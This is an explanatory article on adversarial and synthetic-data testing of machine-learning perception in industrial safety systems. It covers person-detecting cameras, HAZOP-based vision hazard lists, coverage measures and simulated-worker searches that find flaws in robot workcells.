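# Adversarial testing of AI in industrial sensing: test suites from synthetic and field data

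## What is tested, and what makes a test adversarial

Factories, building sites, oil fields and waterworks use machine learning to interpret camera images, vibration signals and pressure curves. These systems detect, for example, a person near a machine, a worn bearing or a fault in a well. Some detections trigger a safety measure, so an error can get somebody hurt. Dangerous events are rare, and a tester may wait years for them to appear in ordinary recordings. Adversarial testing means deliberately looking for hard cases. Testers derive them from lists of hazards, search for them in simulation, insert faults into good recordings, or rebuild them from the logs of real equipment.

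### A camera that has to stop a vehicle

A driverless truck carries pallets through a factory hall. A trained program searches each picture, or frame, from a camera facing along the truck's path for people. When someone steps out from behind a rack, the truck has to brake. The trained program is the *sensing model*, a machine-learning model that turns sensor data into a detection, a diagnosis or an estimate. Stopping for the person is the *safety function*, a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. Besides the model, the safety function depends on a clean lens, working brakes and a rule for how many frames must show a person before the truck reacts.

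*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to this truck at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. Three ceiling cameras monitor the area around a robot arm, which must stop when a person comes near but keep working when an automated vehicle drives past.

Such a model can fail to report a person who is there (a *missed detection*, or false negative) or report a person who is not there (a *false alarm*, or false positive). Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of car detection with laser scanners, the detector discards every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more wrong detections but also more correct ones, which then never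 reach the vehicle's planning software.

*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German certification body DGUV Test, covers cameras that warn the operator of a construction or farm machine. It requires tests for both missed detections and false alarms, because a model that reports a person in every frame would get a perfect score if only missed detections counted. To test for false alarms, the tester sets up a cylinder 80 to 100 cm tall in at least ten places, once covered in high-visibility material and once without it. The system must never report the cylinder as a person.

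*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a car that approaches a stopped car and uses tracking software that remembers earlier detections. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. Test results therefore depend heavily on whether the tester counts frames or whole encounters.

Finally, the truck's *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as lighting, weather, distance and load. Kurzidem and colleagues list each condition in theirs, including a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. DGUV Test runs its trials at 50 to 80,000 lux, without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, and with the machine standing still, so a pass does not cover other conditions.

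### Why a held-out test set says little about rare events

Developers usually test a model on a *held-out test set*, which is labelled data they set aside before training. The score is a fair estimate of performance on more data of the same kind. Suppose the set holds 10,000 frames with one person in each, and ten of those people are crouching. A model that misses all ten and nobody else scores 99.9%. Even finding all ten is weak evidence that a model detects crouching people reliably, because a model that misses one in four could still find all ten by chance.

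A bigger test set from the same source would help with the counting, but it would have the same gaps as the training data. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that people in most public datasets walk or stand upright. A model trained on these datasets is weak on other postures, and a test set from the same source has few images that would expose the weakness. An early paper by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), makes the general point that learned functions can fail in counterintuitive ways that the error on held-out data may not reveal. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, conclude that scores on held-out data deserve little confidence as evidence in a safety argument.

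The Fraunhofer group instead kept adding situations in which common detection algorithms performed poorly, including people hidden behind the boxes they carry and people completely covered by their clothing. Kurzidem and colleagues counted 1,897 missed detections among 7,532 labelled persons, about 25%, in the resulting 2,520 frames. This result shows where the model is weak, but it does not estimate how often the camera would miss a worker on a normal day.

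A well-documented example comes from road cars rather than factories. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its trials. The CR-V's failure had not shown up in the institute's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers and the car earned an "advanced" rating. IIHS tested whole cars and does not know why the two systems struggled, so it is unclear whether the fault lies in a sensing model.

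### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Whether the reflective strips are an adversarial test depends on the definition of "adversarial". Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition and that usage had shifted over time. Three uses matter here.

In security research, an adversarial input is one that an attacker has built to make the model err. Gilmer and colleagues adopt this definition and stress that an input is adversarial because an attacker built it, whether or not it has special properties. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the American standards institute NIST, likewise excludes failures outside adversarial use. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) explains that an attacker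 who wants to change pixel values in a vehicle must reach the memory that holds the picture, while placing a physical object in front of the camera requires no such access. Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

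A second use concerns the worst input within stated limits. Take a recording $x$ with the correct result $y$, and allow any change $\delta$ whose size stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. The tester then looks for the change that does the most damage:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong. There doesn't have to be an attacker. Kurzidem and colleagues give a similar requirement as an example, that noise below a certain size must not add more than 0.01% new errors. In practice the search finds only an approximate maximum, so a model may pass because the search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found less robust than originally reported. The limit on the size of $\delta$ also matters, because shifting a picture by one pixel is a large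 change by the usual measures of size, even though a person would hardly notice it. Testers can also let $\delta$ stand for something other than pixels, such as a worker's walking speed and direction. *Search-based testing* uses an optimiser to look for the scenarios that score worst on a risk measure.

The third use covers situations that are difficult but natural. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that has been knocked over, which defeats every sign detector and can be the result of wind as well as of a person's actions. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that researchers selected because image classifiers fail on them. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) notes that such unmodified but hard pictures have become known as "Natural Adversarial Examples". The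 reflective strips are also an example of this third use.

The distinction changes what a failure means. If a natural situation causes the failure, it is important to know how often that situation occurs. If an attacker causes it, rarity is not reassuring, because an attacker who has found one input that works can reuse it. A worst case found within set limits proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often it would cause a failure.

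Safety testers need all three, and a broad definition works best for them. A *test case* is one input or scenario together with the result that counts as correct. An *adversarial test* is a test case chosen or generated because it is likely to make the system fail, whether or not an attacker is involved. Sahu and Carlan borrow a similar idea from software engineering, where a good test case can reveal a defect. They expect a model's score to fall when good cases are added to the suite.

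### Where test cases come from

*Field data* are sensor recordings from equipment in normal service. They capture the effects of real dirt and vibration on the sensor, which no other source fully reproduces. However, they contain few dangerous events, and their labels are incomplete. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* cannot rule out that a detection counted as wrong in one frame of KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, was of a real object that nobody had labelled.

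Testers make altered recordings by changing one thing in field data. Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to pictures of German traffic signs, and the share of stop signs that their model missed rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. They also added fog to pictures of railway lines, and the overlap between a second model's predicted track and the true track fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Since everything else in the picture stays the same, the tester knows what caused the drop. However, artificial snow may not look like real snow. *Fault injection* applies the same method to measured signals by adding a defined sensor fault, such as drift or a frozen value, to otherwise normal data.

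In simulation, a tester can repeat a vehicle's collision with a virtual worker a thousand times, vary one condition at a time and know the correct answer exactly. The results are only as good as the simulated physics and images. Expert drawings are a simpler method, in which an engineer who knows a process sketches the curve a sensor would show during an event. This works better for pressures and temperatures than for camera images. A drawing can cover an event that no one has recorded, but it can include only what the expert thought of.

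In staged trials, people or dummies act out the situation in front of the real equipment. IIHS and DGUV Test both use this method. It tests the whole system, including the parts around the model, but each run takes time, so there are few runs, usually in good weather.

*Synthetic data* includes altered recordings, simulator output, drawings and the output of generative models. Staged trials fall between synthetic and field data because they produce real sensor readings of a staged event.

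### How a synthetic test misleads

A model can fail a synthetic test even if it would handle the real conditions. Artificial snowflakes may be too large or too white, causing the model to miss a sign it would recognise in any real snowfall. Sahu and Carlan also altered pictures solely to trigger combinations of internal activity in the network that their test set had not triggered, and the model then missed 98.33% of the stop signs. That figure is hard to interpret until someone checks that such pictures can occur on a road, and Sahu and Carlan themselves call for this check on artificial cases.

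The opposite error is to pass the model on a simulated case that it would fail in reality. For example, a simulated worker may stand out clearly from the background when the real one wears grey in front of a grey machine. Both errors come from the *simulation gap*, the difference between how a system behaves on simulated input and on the real input it represents.

A wrong failure is easier to catch than a wrong pass, because an engineer looks at the picture after a failure and may notice that the snow is unrealistic. Passes don't get this review, so a wrong pass can stay in the records until the real event happens. Testers can find such errors by repeating a sample of the synthetic cases, including those that passed, on real equipment and comparing the verdicts.

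Much of the published evidence for synthetic data concerns training, so it does not show whether synthetic data is suitable for testing. A developer who adds synthetic pictures to the training data can still test the model on real ones, and if the score rises, the synthetic pictures helped, however odd they look. When the test data is synthetic, there is no such check. A simulator can therefore be good enough to train a model and still produce misleading test results. The risk is greatest when one simulator supplies both the training and test data, since the model may learn quirks of the simulator that raise its test score. Sahu and Carlan used altered pictures instead of collecting new ones because they lacked resources, and they left open whether synthesised data is adequate for testing.

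### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the truck's camera passes every test. How often might it still fail? Let $p$ be the true chance of failure in one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For a large $p$ a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that luck has a chance of just 5%:

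$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit, exact | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
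| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The test with the ten crouching people above therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of one in four, and showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. In the German trials for warning cameras, DGUV Test requires at least 20 positions for an unconcealed person, each with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and the system must detect the person every time. That makes at least 40 trials, and passing all 40 gives an upper limit of 7.2% on the miss rate. If the tester runs every prescribed posture in both outfits, the count rises to 86 and the limit falls to 3.4%. Passing these trials rules out a high miss rate but cannot establish a very low one.

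Even these limits assume independence. At ten frames per second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video, and if they all show one worker at one bench, they are closer to one test than 3,000. Kurzidem and colleagues make a calculation that depends on the same assumption. With a 25% miss rate per frame, the chance that nine independent frames all miss a person is about 4 in a million, which they compare with a target of fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours. The comparison is loose because it sets a probability per nine frames against a rate per hour. They also warn that the calculation holds only if the misses are independent. They may not be if, for example, a worker bends down to tie a shoe and looks much the same in all nine frames.

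The formula also assumes that the tests are a representative sample of the situations the system will meet, but adversarial tests are deliberately unrepresentative. Testers can't calculate a failure rate in service from the results of a hard suite, whether the system misses 25% of cases or passes every test, unless they also know how often each situation occurs.

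## Vision tests derived from a list of hazards

Testers have to know which situations are hard before they can ask how often those situations occur. They cannot try every possible image, because even a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about $10^{739{,}811}$ different forms. The chemical industry had a similar problem with its plants and developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the flow in a cooling pipe, "no" means that the coolant stops, and "reverse" means that it runs backwards. Experts then work out the consequences of each deviation.

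### Guide words for a camera

In 2015 Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) applied this procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred HAZOP to two other standard methods of risk analysis because it works even when engineers know little about the system, and because its guide words give engineers ideas.

They model a vision system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects and reaches an observer, the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that causes a loss of information. They split the camera into optics and electronics, and they treat the interplay of several objects separately because one object can hide or mirror another. This gives seven parts, which they call locations.

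Each location has its own parameters. For a light source, AIT (2014) lists the number of sources, their position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity and beam width, and wave properties such as polarization. The group combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words come from standard HAZOP, and the other ten concern space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower". According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on the analysis. Several experts worked through the same combinations and compared their results. Some combinations made no sense and others suggested more than one hazard, and the final list had 947 entries.

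### From guide word to test image

For example, the experts read the location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no" as an object without texture, which looks uniform in the picture. Whether that matters depends on the task. The group's example is stereo vision, in which a program finds the same point in the pictures from two cameras and calculates its distance from the shift between them. On a blank surface every spot looks like its neighbours, so the program can't match points reliably.

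An expert next searches a dataset for a picture with such a surface and outlines it. The dataset also contains independently measured distances, so the tester can use the picture as a test case by comparing those distances with the program's results inside the outline. If no picture qualifies, the hazard's entry in the list serves as a rough specification for a new one. For a factory truck with two cameras, the new picture might show a freshly painted wall at the end of an aisle.

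Other entries arise in the same way. Applying "more" to the intensity of a light source leads to overexposed objects, and applying "less" to the transparency of the medium leads to fog.

### What the popular datasets left out

The group then checked three datasets that researchers commonly used to rank stereo programs: two editions of Middlebury, which shows indoor scenes, and KITTI, the driving recordings. Six experts reduced the hazard list to the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision and looked for at least one example of each in the datasets.

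| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 | Error in hazard areas relative to whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.15 to 1.95 times |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 1.47 to 1.97 times |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 1.07 to 2.31 times |

Most of the hazards found involved too much or too little light, blank surfaces, or objects hiding one another. Many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor were missing from all three datasets, so a program could rank highly without being tested on them.

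The last column shows whether the hazards made the task harder. The group ran six stereo programs and counted a pixel as wrong if the calculated shift was off by more than two pixels. The ratios come from a later journal version, reprinted in Zendel (2023), *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Every program had a higher error rate in the outlined areas than in the whole image, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six. Boxes of the same size at random positions were no harder than the whole image, so the small size of the areas does not explain the result.

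The KITTI ratios are the least reliable. The laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also has trouble with reflections and very dark materials, so only 37% of the pixels in the hazard areas had a distance to compare with. Another weakness is that the experts may have recognised difficult areas by eye, with little help from the list. The group could not rule this out because it did not ask other experts to mark difficult areas without the list.

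The list was also hard to apply consistently, because different analysts could read the same general entry in considerably different ways (*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, 2017). Zendel, Honauer and colleagues rewrote the entries for stereo vision as precise descriptions of what a picture must show and merged duplicates, which left 117. None of the five dataset families they examined contained more than 16 of these hazards. Together the datasets covered 48, and 50 did not appear in any of them. Mud and dust are ordinary conditions on a building site, yet the missing hazards included dried mud on one lens and a cloud of particles covering the scene, as well as a cracked lens and one camera out of focus.

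The cracked lens is what the group calls a negative test case. The program should report a failure, since it isn't expected to measure distances correctly through the crack. This matters for a safety function because a truck can stop when its camera reports a fault, but it will drive on if the program returns a plausible but false distance.

The six programs in the first experiment were hand-written rather than trained, so their results are weak evidence about sensing models. The 2017 comparison included a trained neural network, and the pictures with hazards were again concentrated among those where it made the most errors. Zendel later used the list to build WildDash, a test set of road scenes for programs that assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. Each picture is linked to its hazards, so a tester can calculate how much a given hazard lowers a model's score. For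 the second version, Zendel's group trained classifiers to find pictures with known hazards in raw video, which reduces the manual search.

### Simulated aircraft for a collision-warning camera

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to film, so Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues rendered the test images for *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*. They tested an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for small propeller planes. The system's camera films the airspace ahead, and a program looks for other aircraft that might be on a collision course.

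The group first set limits for the simulated world, using the system's requirements and real-world observations. The plane flies at an altitude of 200 to 2,000 metres and a speed of 100 to 200 km/h, in daylight, outside clouds and without rain. Up to three other objects may appear, each of them an airliner, a light aircraft, a glider, a helicopter, a hot-air balloon or a flock of geese. The simulation has six kinds of sky and three kinds of ground. The scenarios follow flight manoeuvres, such as a head-on approach, an overtaking aircraft or two parallel flights, and one scenario has no other aircraft.

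Within each scenario, values such as speed, starting point and direction can vary continuously, so the group had to choose samples. *Low-discrepancy sampling* spreads a fixed number of samples so that the untested gaps stay small, whereas purely random samples form clusters and leave gaps. A logic solver then checks each sample against the rules of the simulated world, for example that aeroplanes do not fly backwards. If too many samples in a row break the rules, the solver constructs a valid one. A renderer turns each valid sample into a short video and records the exact outline of every flying object.

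The first test measured false alarms in scenes without other aircraft, using five flights for each of the 18 combinations of sky and ground. Most false alarms occurred over cities. The program may have handled fine ground detail poorly, or the rendered city may have been too sharp, since haze and limited depth of field soften the ground in real pictures. Simulated haze reduced the false alarms, and the group kept it for the remaining tests. Such corrections are necessary but risky, because a tester who adjusts a simulator until the failures disappear may be hiding a real flaw. Here the flaw was at least partly real, since the program also raised false alarms over houses in real footage from low flights.

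The second test checked for missed detections. The program missed slow objects more often than fast ones and never detected the geese. It separates moving objects from the background, and it classified the balloon as background when the balloon filled most of the picture. In a separate series with an airliner approaching from ahead, the program missed the aircraft more often when it flew directly towards the camera. Parallel flights were only slightly harder than the other scenarios, although the group had expected them to be a particular problem.

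Murschitz and colleagues made nine such observations and report that they verified eight, but the evidence for these eight varies. Real footage supported the findings about clouds, which cause little trouble, and slow objects. The footage for slow objects was a clip of a hovering drone that nobody had labelled because it hadn't seemed critical. For cities and mountains, the nearest match they had was the houses. For the geese, the balloon and the direct approach, they relied on their knowledge of how the program works. For example, it removes small specks as noise, and each goose is a small speck. The program would therefore probably miss real geese, and the group recommended a camera with a higher resolution, but they had no footage of it missing a real flock.

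### Measuring coverage

The group could not determine how complete their tests were. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed a way to measure this for autonomous robots. *Situation coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that a test suite contains. If $S$ is the defined set and $T$ is the set of situations in the suite, the coverage is

$$C = \frac{|T \cap S|}{|S|}$$

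To define $S$, testers usually choose a few factors, divide each into a small number of states and combine them into a grid. Suppose the factors for the factory truck are the person's posture (standing, crouching or lying), the light (bright or dim) and whether the person is carrying a box. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. A person lying on the floor cannot carry a box, so two cells drop out and ten remain. A suite of 40 pictures might be distributed like this:

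| Posture | Bright, no box | Bright, box | Dim, no box | Dim, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Crouching | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lying | 0 | impossible | 0 | impossible |

Five of the ten possible cells contain at least one picture, so the coverage is 50%. Another hundred pictures of people standing in bright light would not change it, but one picture of someone lying in bright light would raise it to 60%. Coverage does not depend on whether the truck passed the tests, or on whether a cell contains one picture or twenty.

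Grids grow quickly, because every new factor multiplies the number of cells. A simpler measure counts only pairs of states from two different factors, such as "crouching" and "dim". The suite in the example contains ten of the 15 possible pairs, so its pairwise coverage is 67%. Sahu and Carlan use this measure in their defect-based testing, which has four steps. First, the tester chooses a measure of data quality and identifies the kind of defect it can reveal. Second, if the test data miss the target value, the tester adds new cases. Third, the tester runs the model on the new cases and checks whether its score falls. Fourth, the tester can repeat the process with another measure for a different kind of defect. Pairwise coverage can reveal missing weather conditions, for example, while added noise shows how sensitive the model is to a poor sensor. When Sahu and Carlan added random noise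 to their railway pictures, the overlap between predicted and true track fell from about 58% to under 5%.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the grid to camera faults. It sorts the causes of poor images into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each cause has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be absent, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection. The six causes in the "use" group allow 144 combinations, and 108 remain after those that contradict known dependencies are removed. Each remaining combination becomes part of a requirement, such as that a car 50 metres from a crossing must detect the pedestrians on or near the crossing under the camera conditions in a given row of the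 grid. A safety case for pedestrian braking can build on requirements of this kind.

The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. Each grid combines only causes from its own group, so none contains a scratched lens in low light. Crossing all five grids would produce about 80 million combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

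*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compares how well situation coverage and random testing find faults deliberately planted in a simple simulated vehicle. The two methods performed similarly, with situation coverage very slightly ahead. The result is for one simple vehicle, but it gives little reason to assume that high coverage means most faults have been found. *SASSI*, by Lesage and Alexander, has since proposed situation coverage for testing robots that work alongside people.

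### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to all of these methods is that a list contains only the hazards its writers thought of. Adding airborne dust as a fourth factor to the truck's grid doubles the number of cells to 20. The same 40 pictures, all taken in clean air, then cover 25% of the cells instead of 50%. Coverage is calculated only from the listed factors, so the 50% figure could not show that dust was missing.

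Sahu and Carlan's railway pictures covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%), but the hand-picked labels for sun, rain and cloud did not include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the model's score dropped sharply. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes leaves out surface reflections that create a ghost image of an object.

Guide words can take experts beyond what they happen to remember. The AIT list includes both missing hazards, fog and a reflecting object so close to the camera that the program mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. A comparison with this second list would have revealed either gap. But guide words only work on the parameters the experts have chosen, so they do not help with a parameter everyone has overlooked.

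The AIT group also never considered its list final. By the time of Zendel's dissertation, it had grown from 947 entries to 1,470. Some of the new entries may only refine old ones, but this much growth suggests that the first version, which nine experts had spent a year on, was far from complete.

A hazard can also be on the list without anyone turning it into the right test. One entry from 2015 describes an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose glare disturbs recognition. The dummy with reflective strips in the IIHS trials fits this description reasonably well. Glare may not be why the two cars failed in those trials, but the entry could have prompted such a test ten years earlier if a reader had thought of clothing. Precise entries like those in the 2017 checklist are easier to turn into tests, but each covers fewer situations.

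Zendel accepts that test data can never fully match the open world. Sahu and Carlan therefore add a monitor that checks each picture during operation and rejects it if the activity inside the network looks unfamiliar. In the snowy pictures that the monitor let through, the network missed 7.9% of stop signs, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. The monitor helped much less against noise designed to make other signs look like stop signs, where the false alarm rate fell only from about 26% to 22%. Sahu and Carlan do not report how many pictures the monitor rejected, so it is unclear whether a truck that has to stop at every rejected picture could use it.

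## Robot workcells: searching for dangerous worker behaviour

Around an industrial robot, the danger often lies in a sequence of movements, whereas a hazard list for a camera mostly describes what a single image shows. For example, a worker can stand safely at a table all morning and then lean forward just as the robot's arm swings past. In 2020 and 2021, three researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published a series of studies that use search-based testing to find such sequences. In these studies, an optimiser controls a simulated worker and varies the worker's behaviour.

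### A cell and its safeguards

*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) starts with a simulated cell where a robot arm moves parts between the two sides of a U-shaped table. Workers can approach the table through a zone monitored by a laser scanner, or enter from the back through a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening. Fences block all other access. When a worker enters the zone or breaks a beam, the sensor sends the robot a stop signal.

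The robot takes time to stop after a worker enters the monitored zone. If the sensor delay and braking together take half a second, a worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed in the safety standard ISO 13855, covers 0.8 metres in that time. The worker's outstretched arm adds roughly another 0.8 metres, so the edge of the zone has to be about 1.6 metres from the robot's path, or further if the worker leans forward. Even if the zone is slightly too narrow, most approaches do not end in a collision, because the robot's arm would also have to be at the near end of its path at that moment.

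Other cells slow the robot down before stopping it. In a typical arrangement from *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025), the robot runs at half speed when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. Speed limits can also keep the force of a collision below the maximum that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets for each region of the body.

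Engineers often have a simulation of the cell before it is built, but the simulated worker usually follows the planned workflow, standing in the right place and waiting as planned. A gap in the fence has no effect in the simulation because nobody reaches through it. Repeating the simulation doesn't help, since a pre-programmed robot does the same thing each time. Safety standards require the hazard analysis to cover workers' mistakes too, but in 2021 analysts still relied mainly on experience and checklists to identify them.

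### Steering the virtual worker

In the 2020 study, the algorithm chooses a new action for the worker every 200 milliseconds. Each action combines one of five walking moves (straight ahead, or a turn of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) with one of six positions of the upper body, such as upright or bending forward. A run consists of eight actions, each chosen from these 30 combinations, so there are $30^8$, or about 656 billion, possible runs.

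Including separate arm movements would have multiplied this number again, so the program instead checks at every step whether the worker's arm could reach the robot from the current position. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) refined this check with a jointed arm that can reach around a fence or through an opening. It also let the worker stand still, which raised the number of actions to 36.

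A run lasts only 1.6 seconds and the worker can walk at most 2.6 metres in that time, so the starting point matters a great deal. In the first study, the group used one starting point for the flaw at the upper end of the cell and another for the two at the lower end, arguing that any user would choose sensible places. A user who does not know where the flaw is would have to try several starting points.

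The algorithm also needs a score that shows whether it is getting closer to an accident. The second study treats a situation as unsafe when the worker touches the robot and the estimated collision force $F$ exceeds the limit $F_{\max}$ for that part of the body. The danger level $D$ covers less serious situations too:

$$D = \begin{cases} F/F_{\max} & \text{contact} \\ \min\left(\dfrac{F}{F_{\max}}\, e^{-d},\ 1\right) & \text{no contact, distance } d \le 1.5 \text{ m} \\ 0.01 & \text{further away, or fully behind a barrier} \end{cases}$$

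When the worker and robot are not in contact, $F$ is the force that a collision between their nearest parts would produce. A run that reaches an unsafe situation earns a fixed reward, and any other run ends with a penalty of $-1/D$. The penalty is −100 if the worker finishes far from the robot, but only about −1.65 if the worker finishes half a metre from an arm that would hit with exactly the permitted force. This difference lets the algorithm distinguish promising runs from useless ones long before it has produced a collision.

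### Monte Carlo tree search

To choose the actions, the group used *Monte Carlo tree search*, an algorithm that records its earlier attempts as a branching tree. Each branch is an action and each node is the situation that the action leads to. One run goes like this:

1. The worker starts in the initial situation. At each node the algorithm either tries a new random action or repeats one it has tried there before. The more often it has visited a node, the more different actions it allows itself to try.
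2. To repeat an action, it picks the one with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + k\sqrt{N(s)/N(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of earlier runs that took action $a$ in situation $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action was the choice there, and $k$ is a constant. The second term favours actions with few attempts, so one bad result does not rule an action out for good.
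3. When the run reaches a new node, the remaining actions are random.
4. The algorithm uses the final score to update $Q$ for every action along the path, resets the simulation and starts again.

The program logs each unsafe situation with the actions that led to it, and an engineer replays the sequence to judge whether it is realistic. This review is necessary because the simulation exaggerates some dangers. It uses the robot's speed but not its direction, so touching an arm that is moving away can count as a dangerous collision.

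The procedure comes from *adaptive stress testing*, a method by Lee and colleagues in which a learning algorithm changes the conditions of a simulation to make a system fail. Researchers had already applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. The original method also rewards the algorithm for choosing probable actions, which favours likely failures. Huck and colleagues removed this reward to find hazards regardless of probability, so the sequences they find may be very unlikely in practice.

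### Nine planted flaws

In their first study, Huck and colleagues planted three flaws in an otherwise safe cell. They narrowed the scanner's zone, moved the robot so that its elbow stuck out into the maintenance bay, and removed part of the fence. For each flaw, they ran ten searches with each method, allowing up to 200 runs per search. A random search, which picks every action by chance, found the scanner flaw in three searches, the robot flaw in three and the fence flaw in eight. The basic tree search found them in ten, eight and ten searches respectively, and needed fewer than half as many runs on average.

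The second study used six workplaces, designed by people who had not worked on the method, so that the flaws would not be too easy to find. Each search could use up to 320 runs, and ten searches were again run with each method in each workplace.

| Workplace | Planted flaw | Average runs, tree search | Average runs, random | Searches that missed it (tree / random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a feed opening | Opening too close to the robot's path | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 / 0 |
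| Sensor mat in front of the cell | Worker can walk around the mat and reach behind the fence | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 / 4 |
| Robot that slows down near people | Reduced speed is safe for the arms but not for the head | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 / 1 |
| Light curtain | Robot can't stop in time at one point of its path | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Two robots with separate scanner zones | Entering one zone leaves the other robot running within reach | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 / 2 |
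| Robot carrying a heavy workpiece | Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 / 0 |

The tree search missed a flaw in one of its 60 searches, and the random search in seven of its 60. Huck and colleagues call the difference in speed significant in all six workplaces, but that claim is too strong for some of them. For the robot that slows down, the standard deviations are 46 and 113 runs, so a gap of 33 runs between two sets of ten searches could easily be chance. The more convincing evidence is that the tree search was faster on average in every workplace, and for all three flaws in the first study.

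Random search still did well, finding the flaw in 53 of 60 searches. Guided search saved the most runs with the two scanner zones and prevented the most missed flaws with the sensor mat. Both accidents require a particular combination of walking and reaching.

The tree search's only miss shows a weakness in the scoring. In the cell with the sensor mat, the search found a collision below the force limit and kept returning to it. By the formula above, a contact at 90% of the limit scores about −1.1, close to the best score a harmless run can get, so the scoring did little to direct the search elsewhere. In a cell with two flaws, the search may likewise keep finding the easier one. In the first study, the user has to repair each flaw and restart the search to find the next.

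### Starting from the normal workflow

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) replaces random steps and bends, a crude model of someone at work, with work steps. In its scenario, a worker brings parts to a robot arm, which machines them and loads them onto a driverless vehicle. The normal cycle has six steps: walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down, and wait for the vehicle to return. The group again built in flaws, so that both the arm and the vehicle could hit a worker who departed from this cycle.

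Four kinds of step in six positions give 4,096 possible sequences. The worker can also walk faster or slower and put the part down in different places on the table. Testing just five values each for the walking speed and the two table coordinates would mean simulating 512,000 behaviours.

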